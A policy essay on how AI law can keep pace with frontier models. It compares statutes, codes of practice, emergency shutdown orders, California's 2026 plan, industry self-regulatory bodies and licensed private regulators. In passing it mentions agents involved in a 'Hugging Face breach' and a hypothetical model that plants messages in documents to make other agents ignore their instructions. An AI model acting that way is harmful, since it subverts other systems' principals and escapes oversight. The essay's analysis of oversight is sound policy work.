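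California's SB 53 uses a weaker tool. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law based on new technology, outside comments and international standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. They cover, among other things, which models and developers fall under the law, but legislators have to pass a bill to adopt them. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule. That would have made changes faster, whereas an annual report mostly reminds legislators of the subject.

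A rule with an expiry date, by contrast, ends if the legislature does nothing, which made an early rule more attractive in the value-of-waiting example. But good rules expire too, and a company that dislikes one only has to delay the renewal vote. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider the rule. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

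### Sandboxes and triggers

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for some months and on a limited scale. Under the AI Act, the company and the regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator can't fine the company for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. The company is still liable for harm to other people, and the regulator can stop the trial if a serious risk appears. A final report records what they learned, which may later improve the general rules.

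Sandboxes suit a hiring tool or a medical product better than a frontier model, because they depend on the trial staying small. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate. For frontier models, a sandbox might be more useful for trying out new evaluations. A regulator could run a proposed evaluation on an older model before requiring it for new ones.

Triggers let people decide how to respond before an emergency. Under a simple trigger in the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10^25 threshold. The duties for systemic risk follow unless the developer can show that the model is an exception. Nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents is also a trigger, but the company can remove it.

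In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a trigger for AI systems that do AI research. The government would specify in advance what level of automation is likely to pose severe risks. Past that level, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing research this way would do more good than harm, but they argue that the option won't exist without preparation.

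A trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. A developer that runs the test and knows the threshold has a reason to choose a version of the test on which its model scores just below that threshold. A trigger also won't respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure.

### Emergency orders in aviation

An emergency order is a binding instruction that takes effect at once, before the usual consultation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used such orders for decades. When it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring owners to fix it. Normally it first publishes a proposal and takes comments. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners and operators, who must comply once they receive it. The FAA publishes the directive and takes comments afterwards.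 Anyone with a substantial interest generally has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the directive, which stays in force unless the court suspends it.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until the airlines had inspected them. It acted a month before accident investigators reported that four bolts had been missing.

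Lifting the order took longer than issuing it. The FAA first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, but Boeing had to revise its instructions. The agency approved the final method only on January 24, and the first of the grounded planes carried passengers again on January 26. An agency can ground a plane without knowing what went wrong, but it needs a good idea of how to tell that the problem is fixed before it lets the plane fly again. Lifting an order would probably be even harder for an AI regulator, which often won't have an accepted test for whether the problem is gone.

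The FAA could act in a day because Congress had already given it the power, it knew which aircraft had the panel, and an airline can park a plane. No comparable public register lists every place where a company runs a frontier model, and some copies may be on servers the developer doesn't control.

The EU has a partial equivalent for AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only where "necessary and appropriate", and it may first open a dialogue with the developer. This power also mainly covers models on the European market, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly in research or testing.

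### California's recommendations

California's November 2026 plan is closer to the FAA model. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to develop it by November 16, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of what he asked for, including a shutdown capability, had been in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The agencies produced an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in 59 days, with advice from four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on November 18 as "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

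The plan has four main parts:

- The state sets baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, in place of standards that each company writes for itself.
- Independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment, and give regulators their findings without redactions.
- State officials can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

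Random Lengths News, which reprinted the governor's announcement, lists the same powers. Testing during training is a large change from existing state law. It would apply even to unreleased models, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach. The standards would be easier to update than a statute, because licensed verifiers would turn them into test procedures.

Officials could use the shutdown power only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. According to UA.News, they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The developer could ask a court to block the order in the meantime. The state's emergency office would then investigate each case and update its safety guidance, which could improve the rules for all models.

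The state would hold the cap on self-improvement in reserve. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) notes, and the state could limit that work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The report adds, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes and objects to that sentence. The campaign wants an immediate cap because it thinks that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

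They disagree largely about whether the evidence will come in time. A standby power is attractive if automated research becomes risky gradually and the state can see it happening. It is much less attractive if the dangerous period lasts only a few weeks, or if the company's own reports are the only warning. Deciding whether there is a "material risk of catastrophe" also takes judgement, so officials could spend those weeks arguing about whether the threshold had been met. A numerical trigger would be faster, but nobody has yet shown which number to use.

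### From the report to a bill

By early December 2026, no legislator had introduced a bill based on the report, because California's legislature was between sessions. All pending bills lapsed on November 30. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 and then recesses until January 4, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

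Newsom said on December 1, however, that four legislators had prepared bills drawing on the report, without naming them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that state senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and his colleague Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

Newsom wanted the legislature to act within 30 days, before he leaves office. Otherwise, he expected it to take five or six months longer, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). Micheli thinks a December special session is unlikely. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January 4 and has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

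California moved quickly after *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report, that September, but the bill was already before the legislature when the report was published. A bill that passes in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 13 months after the new report. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but that usually needs a two-thirds vote.

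To save time, Newsom also plans an executive order that would let agencies begin their administrative work before the bills pass. The order can't create a shutdown power, but agencies could have trained staff and draft procedures ready if the legislature creates one. If the bills fail, the state loses only what it spent on preparation.

### Federal versions

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a milder federal design. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Congress would make this compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could update its standards and take on new duties over time. It could recommend changes to a model but not approve or block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

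Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI reasonably worries that an understaffed agency with no deadline could hold up harmless products indefinitely, but its plan makes the public bear the risk of the agency's weakness. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, since renamed, had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Congress could instead let the agency extend the deadline once for a stated reason, or have a missed deadline delay only the models that an early test had flagged.

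The blueprint also limits incident reports to deployed models, so the duty to report would probably not have covered the internal model in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI does propose regular outside assessments of powerful internal systems, which would provide some of the same information but might come months after an incident. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so a federal system without blocking powers could replace a state system that has them.

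*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills in Congress that go further and would let the government block dangerous models. They are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

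The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to stop a model, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, they could by then handle tasks about 23 times as long. It makes sense to create the emergency power first, because the agency needs time to build everything else. For those 18 months, though, officials would lack much of the testing that should help them decide when to stop a model.

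### One new capability, three kinds of law

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer's staff find that a model already on sale can get other companies' AI agents to ignore their instructions by leaving messages in ordinary documents. No official test covers this. The dates below assume that each kind of law is already in force.

If a statute fixes the list of tests, the developer complies as long as the model passes them. A legislator introduces an amendment in April, and the legislature passes it in September, about as quickly as California passed SB 53. The amendment takes effect on January 1, 2028.

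Under a code of practice, signatories already have to look into new systemic risks, so the developer should start work in March. But it would choose its own method, and a rival could choose an easier one. If experts took three months to agree on a common test and the Commission took another 22 days to assess it, as it did in 2025, the new version would be ready on June 23.

Under an emergency power like California's, the developer reports the danger by March 2 but declines to restrict the model. On March 5, the state orders the developer to switch off the model's ability to write to shared documents.

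| Type of law | First official action | Days after discovery | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with fixed tests | January 1, 2028 | 306 | 5.7 times |
| Code of practice | June 23, 2027 | 114 | 1.9 times |
| Emergency order | March 5, 2027 | 4 | Almost none |

The emergency order looks best in the table, but it covers only one model, and a competitor's model could have the same problem without the competitor knowing. The state also needs compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which is hard to produce when nobody has a test. If the developer's staff had found something odd but not yet understood it, officials might have had no grounds for an order until somebody used the capability to do harm.

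A law could combine the tools. The order would contain the first model, and an interim rule could add a new test for every developer by about April 12, six weeks after the discovery, with public comments to follow. The scientific work might then become the slowest part. METR needed six months to replace a set of tasks that had become too easy for models, so a test written in six weeks would probably be crude, which is a good reason to give it an early expiry date.

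### Planning around rules that move

Companies object that they can't plan for rules that keep changing. A developer may spend months training a model, then find that the model has to pass a test that didn't exist when the work began. Smaller firms would find it harder to keep up, because they have fewer lawyers and less spare computing power.

An agency can reduce this problem by changing the tests on a fixed schedule, publishing drafts and giving written reasons. New tests could apply only to models whose training starts later, unless the agency finds an urgent danger. OpenAI also asks for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. These measures slow changes down somewhat, but most changes aren't urgent enough for that to matter. Fixed statutes can also be unpredictable, as when the EU delayed its high-risk duties at the last minute.

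### Whether the courts would allow it

Courts can strike down a rule if the legislature gave the agency too little guidance or did not clearly grant the power. The US Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test is fairly easy to meet, and in June 2025 the court upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission. The court is stricter when an agency claims a sweeping power under a vague or old law.

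In November 2021, the federal workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule 69 days later because it considered the rule a general public health measure, and the law allowed only workplace safety standards. An AI agency that read an old consumer law broadly to halt a training run could expect a similar result.

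Legislators can lower this risk by stating plainly in the statute the dangers it covers, the actions the agency may take and the evidence it needs. Even the *Loper Bright* decision accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion within limits. Legislators can also add a severability clause, so that if a court strikes down one part of the statute, such as the cap on self-improvement, other parts, such as the reporting duties, can survive.

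### Abuse of emergency powers

A shutdown power could be ruinous if misused. An official could use it to punish a company that criticised the government, or just threaten to. The worry is realistic, given the senior federal official's warning about export controls for companies that don't "cooperate". Fist and colleagues also want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that somebody could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

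California's conditions answer part of this. Officials need strong evidence and must use the mildest measure that works, and their order can be challenged in court and is reviewed afterwards. But the order would stay in force while the court considered it, and even a few weeks offline could badly damage a company that turned out to be right. A stricter design would have the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it, so the state would have to justify the shutdown instead of the developer having to prove safety.

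Requiring an emergency to be renewed is a weak check if the office that declared it can also renew it. American presidents, for example, must renew a national emergency every year or it ends, yet they have kept the one over Iran going since 1979. Renewal by a court or legislature is a stronger check, though judges would need technical help to decide within days whether a model is dangerous.

### Rules that loosen quickly

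If an agency can add a test in six weeks, a new administration can remove one just as quickly. Some bills make rules easier to loosen than to tighten, as the original FRONTIER Act apparently did with its size thresholds.

Legislators can set a minimum in the statute that the agency may exceed but not go below. They can also let the agency tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after public comment and with published evidence. A strict rule that proves useless will then last longer, so an expiry date for emergency tests seems a better compromise than making every increase permanent.

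An administration can also weaken oversight without changing any rule. CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026, and officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Flexible rules are especially vulnerable to such changes because an agency that has lost its experts may stop updating the tests, even though the law still requires testing. A statute can require the agency to publish its results and protect its leaders from sudden dismissal, but Congress still has to fund the agency.

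## How would an industry rule-making body under government supervision work?

An agency that depends on Congress for money can lose its experts within a year. American finance avoids part of this problem by making the industry pay for its own rule-maker. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Despite the name, a member can't rewrite or ignore the rules by itself, the way an AI developer can with its own safety framework.

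Several people, including the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI in 2026. Most of them had in mind the example of the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates brokers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the two divide the work.

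Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade, whereas a company that wants to list its shares can choose between stock exchanges, which are also SROs with their own rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business for good. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

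The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the SEC's own powers. The SEC can reduce a penalty it finds excessive, rewrite a FINRA rule after public comment, and remove a director who wilfully abuses the position. If an SRO fails without good reason to enforce its rules, the SEC can suspend or revoke its registration. An SRO that is lenient with its members therefore risks being shut down, at least if the SEC monitors it closely.

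### Two tracks for changing a rule

FINRA has to file every proposed rule change with the SEC. A substantial change goes through these steps:

1. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. It normally can't approve the change in the first 30 days.
2. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC approves the change, rejects it or opens formal proceedings. It can take up to 45 more days if it explains why.
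3. If the SEC opens proceedings, FINRA can have a hearing. The SEC then has to decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 days with an extension.
4. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved.

A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it. (Thomas says it takes effect on publication, but the statute requires only filing.) The SEC can suspend the change within the next 60 days, and if it does, it must open the same formal proceedings. FINRA itself labels a change as minor. The law allows that label for fees, internal administration, interpretations of existing rules and any other categories the SEC adds by rule. In an emergency, the SEC can also put any change into effect at once to protect investors or the markets.

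Ordinary agency rulemaking has no overall deadline comparable to those for FINRA's rules, but those deadlines cover only the SEC's review. FINRA can spend as long as it likes drafting a rule and persuading its members before filing it.

### An SRO for frontier developers

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, published his plan for AI in April 2026. Under it, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The thresholds might be based on computing power, revenue and research spending, and would be meant to cover frontier developers without keeping out new ones. The agency could draw on CAISI's expertise but would be separate from it.

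The SRO would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group in which developers already coordinate some of their work on risk. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but membership is voluntary and no agency supervises the Forum. Under the plan, the agency would recognise the Forum as the SRO, approve its independent directors and have the final say on its rules and penalties. Developers' fees would fund the Forum, so it could offer market salaries. Developers could also lend it safety researchers to help write audit rules.

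The rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. They could require minimum testing periods, outside audits or that developers spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. A developer that broke the rules could face a fine, a temporary suspension of its model or, in an extreme case, a ban from operating.

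Thomas's main argument is about competition. In the earlier example of two developers, each gained by releasing an unsafe model whatever the other did. Suspending the model takes away that gain, and a rich company can't treat a suspension as a cost of doing business, as it can a fine. Because Congress would set up the body by statute, rivals could also agree on common safety rules without risking an antitrust case.

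The argument assumes that every developer that matters is a member. A company just below the thresholds, or one outside the United States, could still release models while the members held theirs back.

### From a test result to a suspension

In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. Under the Forum's rules, the developer would have to submit the results of further safety tests before releasing the model. If those results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or give up the release. If it released the model without finishing the process, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the supervising agency could sue to have the model suspended, provided Congress had given it that power.

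The threshold in this example is a trigger, and the agency can act on it from outside the industry by suing. But many real cases would be harder. The developer seems to run the tests itself, so it could aim for a low score. The suspension comes after release, when thousands of people may already have copied an open-weight model. The example also begins with a model that is nearly ready for sale, which the main model in the Hugging Face breach was not. An SRO's rules could cover internal use, but only if they were written to do so.

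Appeals could also slow enforcement. A FINRA member can appeal within FINRA before a penalty becomes final. After that, requesting an SEC review doesn't pause the penalty unless the SEC agrees to pause it. An AI SRO would need to suspend a model first and hear the internal appeal afterwards. FINRA has expedited proceedings for some urgent cases, although a court recently limited how it can use them.

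### Google, Hassabis and the electricity grid

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article, proposed its own version, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, "frontier model" could mean one trained with 10^26 computing operations, until the FARO or a government standards institute wrote a definition based on what models can do. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO.

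The FARO would start with much weaker checks than Thomas wants. Each developer would keep writing its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had adopted common standards, it could require audits against those instead. In Google's short summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary".

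Such an audit could catch a company that ignored its own rules, but not one whose rules were too weak. Google also does not say what would happen to a developer that refused to join. It cites both FINRA and the American Medical Association as precedents, even though American doctors can practise without belonging to the latter.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more demanding plan on July 14. His standards body would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. Most of its board would be independent, and industry, government and open-source projects would also have representatives, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier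 model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes Hassabis as saying the compulsory stage "could quickly follow". Much would depend on who decided that the tests were ready, because developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Competing developers would find that hard to arrange by themselves.

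Fortune (2026) called the plan politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly said it did not want a licensing system. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed it within about a day. Amodei instead wants a federal agency that can block a release from the start. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the main disagreement is whether the government alone should have the final say.

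An earlier proposal is modelled on the regulation of the electricity grid. After blackouts across the north-eastern United States in 2003, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversight of reliability rules, but left an existing industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write the rules and do most of the enforcement. The commission approves the association's standards and can ask for new ones, and grid operators have to follow them. Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA, suggested the same arrangement for AI developers, with the Frontier Model Forum as a possible starting point. He wants a technically competent agency to oversee the arrangement and civil society to have a say in it. He admits that nobody is ready for it yet, since the grid's system developed over decades.

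The companies have begun to organise a looser body than one supervised by government. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the joint work on September 15. The three first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the Standards Authority they now plan would have no federal oversight, and that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

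According to 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a White House draft order for a public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. The Authority would write rules for incident reports, accredit auditors and support outside testing before release. As of September, the companies had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would run tests itself.

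| Proposal | Must developers join? | Who writes the rules? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Yes, above set thresholds | The Frontier Model Forum | A new federal agency |
| Google | Apparently, but audits start as voluntary | The FARO, with each developer writing its own framework at first | A federal department |
| Hassabis | Not at first, but later they must pass its tests to enter the US market | A body with a majority-independent board | A federal overseer |
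| Covino | Yes | An industry body | A federal commission |
| Standards Authority | Undecided, and no law requires it | The Authority | No government body |

The Standards Authority resembles FINRA mainly in that the industry would run and fund it. Unlike Responsible Care in its first decade, it would have accredited auditors. But no agency could make it enforce its rules, and no law would stop a developer from leaving.

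### Voluntary technical standards

Some scholars would rely on voluntary standards. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private technical standards adapt to changing technology better than regulation does. Engineers, companies and other interested groups agree on such standards in bodies like the one that maintains the internet's basic protocols, and the market decides which ones succeed. The people who write them work close to the technology, so they can respond quickly when it changes. Rival standards can also compete, which helps the industry learn what works.

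Mueller and Yoo accept that these standards aren't binding and that companies can capture the process. They think this approach should be compared with actual regulation, which also has faults, rather than with an ideal system.

The comparison is fair, but the standards for the EU's AI Act were late, which counts against the claim about speed. Companies agree on a standard quickly when they all gain from using it, as with a plug or an internet protocol. A safety standard is different because each developer may gain most if its rivals comply and it doesn't.

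Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". It cites the Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold, which experts from many countries agree on and national regulators enforce. An SRO could likewise make a good private standard binding. Google suggests that the FARO do this with existing industry standards.

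### Would an SRO solve the pacing problem?

Thomas claims that the SRO's way of making rules "solves the pacing problem". One way to check this is to use the earlier example, in which a developer's staff discover a new capability on March 1, 2027. Suppose an SRO with FINRA's deadlines already exists, it takes six weeks to write a test, and the supervising agency publishes the proposal the day it arrives.

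| What happens to the proposal | New test takes effect | Days after discovery | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a minor change | April 12 | 42 | 1.3 times |
| The agency approves it at 45 days | May 27 | 87 | 1.6 times |
| The agency opens proceedings and takes 180 days | October 9 | 222 | 3.5 times |
| The agency also uses the 60-day extension | December 8 | 282 | 5 times |

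An amended statute took 306 days in the same example. An SRO could be seven times as fast if the new test counts as minor, but only 24 days faster if the agency uses all the time it is allowed. Under the securities statute, a new test probably wouldn't count as minor, because it does more than interpret an existing rule. Thomas wants updates to benchmarks and test procedures to take effect at once, and Congress would have to write that into the law.

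An SRO could also use the fast track to loosen a rule. It could file an easier test as a minor change and start using it the same day, unless Congress reserved the fast track for stricter rules.

A bigger problem is that the body must be set up first. Hassabis wanted his proposed body operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but only a voluntary stage could start without Congress. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The grid's industry association was decades old when the 2003 blackouts happened, yet its standards became compulsory only in June 2007.

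Even after a law passes, the agency has to approve the new SRO. Under the securities statute, the SEC has 90 days from publication of an application to approve it or open proceedings, which can last until day 270, or longer if the applicant agrees. If task length doubles every four months, as estimated, it would reach 1.7 times its starting level in 90 days and 4.7 times in 270.

A voluntary body could shorten the wait by hiring staff and trying out tests while Congress debated, so that a later law could adopt what worked. Congress could also use the body as an excuse to do nothing. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about a risk by setting up a new institution.

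In April, Thomas thought an SRO was the easiest kind of regulation to pass, because safety advocates would get binding rules and companies would help write them. This looks less certain now because Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a framework in October in which a government institute writes the standards.

An SRO also wouldn't shorten response time just by writing rules quickly. It would have learned of OpenAI's June 27 security alert only if a rule required the company to report it or if one of the SRO's examiners was at the company. It might have helped indirectly by requiring every developer to follow a rule like OpenAI's later 30-minute one. To stop a test directly, it would need staff on call, access to the company's monitoring and the power to order a halt.

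### A dozen powerful members

The usual worry about an SRO is capture by its members. FINRA has thousands of members, so most have little influence. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen, and Thomas acknowledges that each would have outsized political influence. He proposes independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also points out that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas an SRO would at least have to propose its rules in public.

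An independent majority on the board could be hard to arrange. Thomas would give every member company a seat, so with 12 members, a majority would require 13 independent directors and a board of 25. Members could share a few seats instead, but then somebody would have to choose which companies got them. Experts with no ties to the industry may also be scarce. According to 李, one reported candidate for scientific adviser to the companies' planned Standards Authority sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, although the organisers had not yet formally approached everyone on their list.

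A weak supervisor may be a greater danger than a board friendly to industry. The SEC can match FINRA's budget, but an industry-funded SRO could easily outspend an agency as small as CAISI. Under FINRA's deadlines, a proposed rule change becomes binding if the agency has no time to examine it. In AI, the same deadlines would favour a body that submitted more proposals than the agency could read. Congress could instead have changes that loosen a rule lapse unless the agency approves them.

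Brookings has called the idea of "exclusive industry self-regulation" somewhere between naïveté and hubris. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is formally supervised by the government, but it would come close to exclusive self-regulation if its supervisor couldn't follow what it was doing.

### New entrants and open models

Incumbents could also write rules that keep competitors out. Thomas thinks this risk is small because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying adds little. He also expects public comment to expose unfair rules before they take effect. Hassabis would exempt below-frontier models built by start-ups and academics, which The Decoder says avoids the charge of regulatory capture.

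These replies are less convincing for a well-funded developer of open-weight models. Suppose the SRO required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. A closed developer could comply cheaply, but an open developer couldn't comply however much it spent. The rule might still be right, but the open developer's competitors shouldn't decide whether it is.

The supervising agency could help protect competition. The SEC can overturn a self-regulatory organization's refusal to admit a member, or reduce a penalty, if the decision places an unnecessary burden on competition. An AI agency could apply the same test to every new rule, but the companies' planned Standards Authority would have no agency to do this. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the Authority's first round of evaluations, although its standards might apply to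 them later. Some people fear that these developers would have little part in writing those standards.

Chinese developers are a further difficulty. As TechCentral notes, Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make them submit their models. It could keep them out of the US market, but Americans could still download open weights published abroad.

### How much power can Congress give a private body?

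American courts limit how much government power Congress can hand to private organisations. This limit, called the private nondelegation doctrine, dates from 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, the court upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

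An AI agency would therefore need real control over the SRO, which is why Thomas gives it the final say. The power to approve and reject rules may not be enough. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private body that regulates safety in horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the body's rules. Within weeks, Congress let the commission change them. An AI law would be safer in court if it let the agency rewrite the SRO's rules, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. Covino describes a weaker power for the grid, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves standards and asks for new ones.

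The doctrine can conflict with the need for speed when an SRO imposes penalties. In 2024, an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through an expedited proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI SRO that ordered a developer to switch off a model at once might face the same objection. Congress could reduce this risk by having a government official issue the emergency order on the SRO's advice. But the official would have to understand the evidence within hours, so the government would need some expertise of its own.

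## How would licensed private regulators and independent verifiers work?

A government could also leave the technical work to private specialists and focus on checking that they do it well. In a regulatory market, the government licenses several private regulators, which are separate from the developers and compete for their business. An SRO, by contrast, is a single rule-maker that developers share and help to run.

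Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed licensed private regulators for AI in 2019. Their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, describes two gaps in AI governance. Governments lack the technical skill to write precise rules for AI. Industry bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark propose that government choose the goals and private firms develop the methods for meeting them.

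### How the market would run

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires each AI company to hire a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The company can choose between regulators and switch later.
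4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and imposes any penalties that the government has authorised.
5. The government audits the results. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, open or closed, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, the company would have to persuade a group of experts that its tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. At first, the experts would judge case by case what counts as high confidence, and they would add more specific measures as they learned.

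Competition is supposed to speed up the development of regulatory methods. A regulator that finds a cheaper or less disruptive way to achieve the required outcome wins clients, which gives investors a reason to fund new tests and engineers a reason to leave AI companies and start regulators. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to invent such tools. That seems too pessimistic, since the British government's AISI built the simulated network attacks described earlier, but few governments have an AISI.

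A private regulator could change a test quickly. In the earlier example, a developer's staff discover a new capability on March 1, 2027. If a private regulator needed six weeks to write a test, it could start using it on April 12 without seeking approval. But the test would cover only that regulator's clients. If a dozen frontier developers were divided among five regulators, the test would cover two or three of them until the other regulators adopted similar tests. The required outcomes would still change only as fast as the government could revise them. If the licence covered only biological weapons, no regulator would have to look for anything else.

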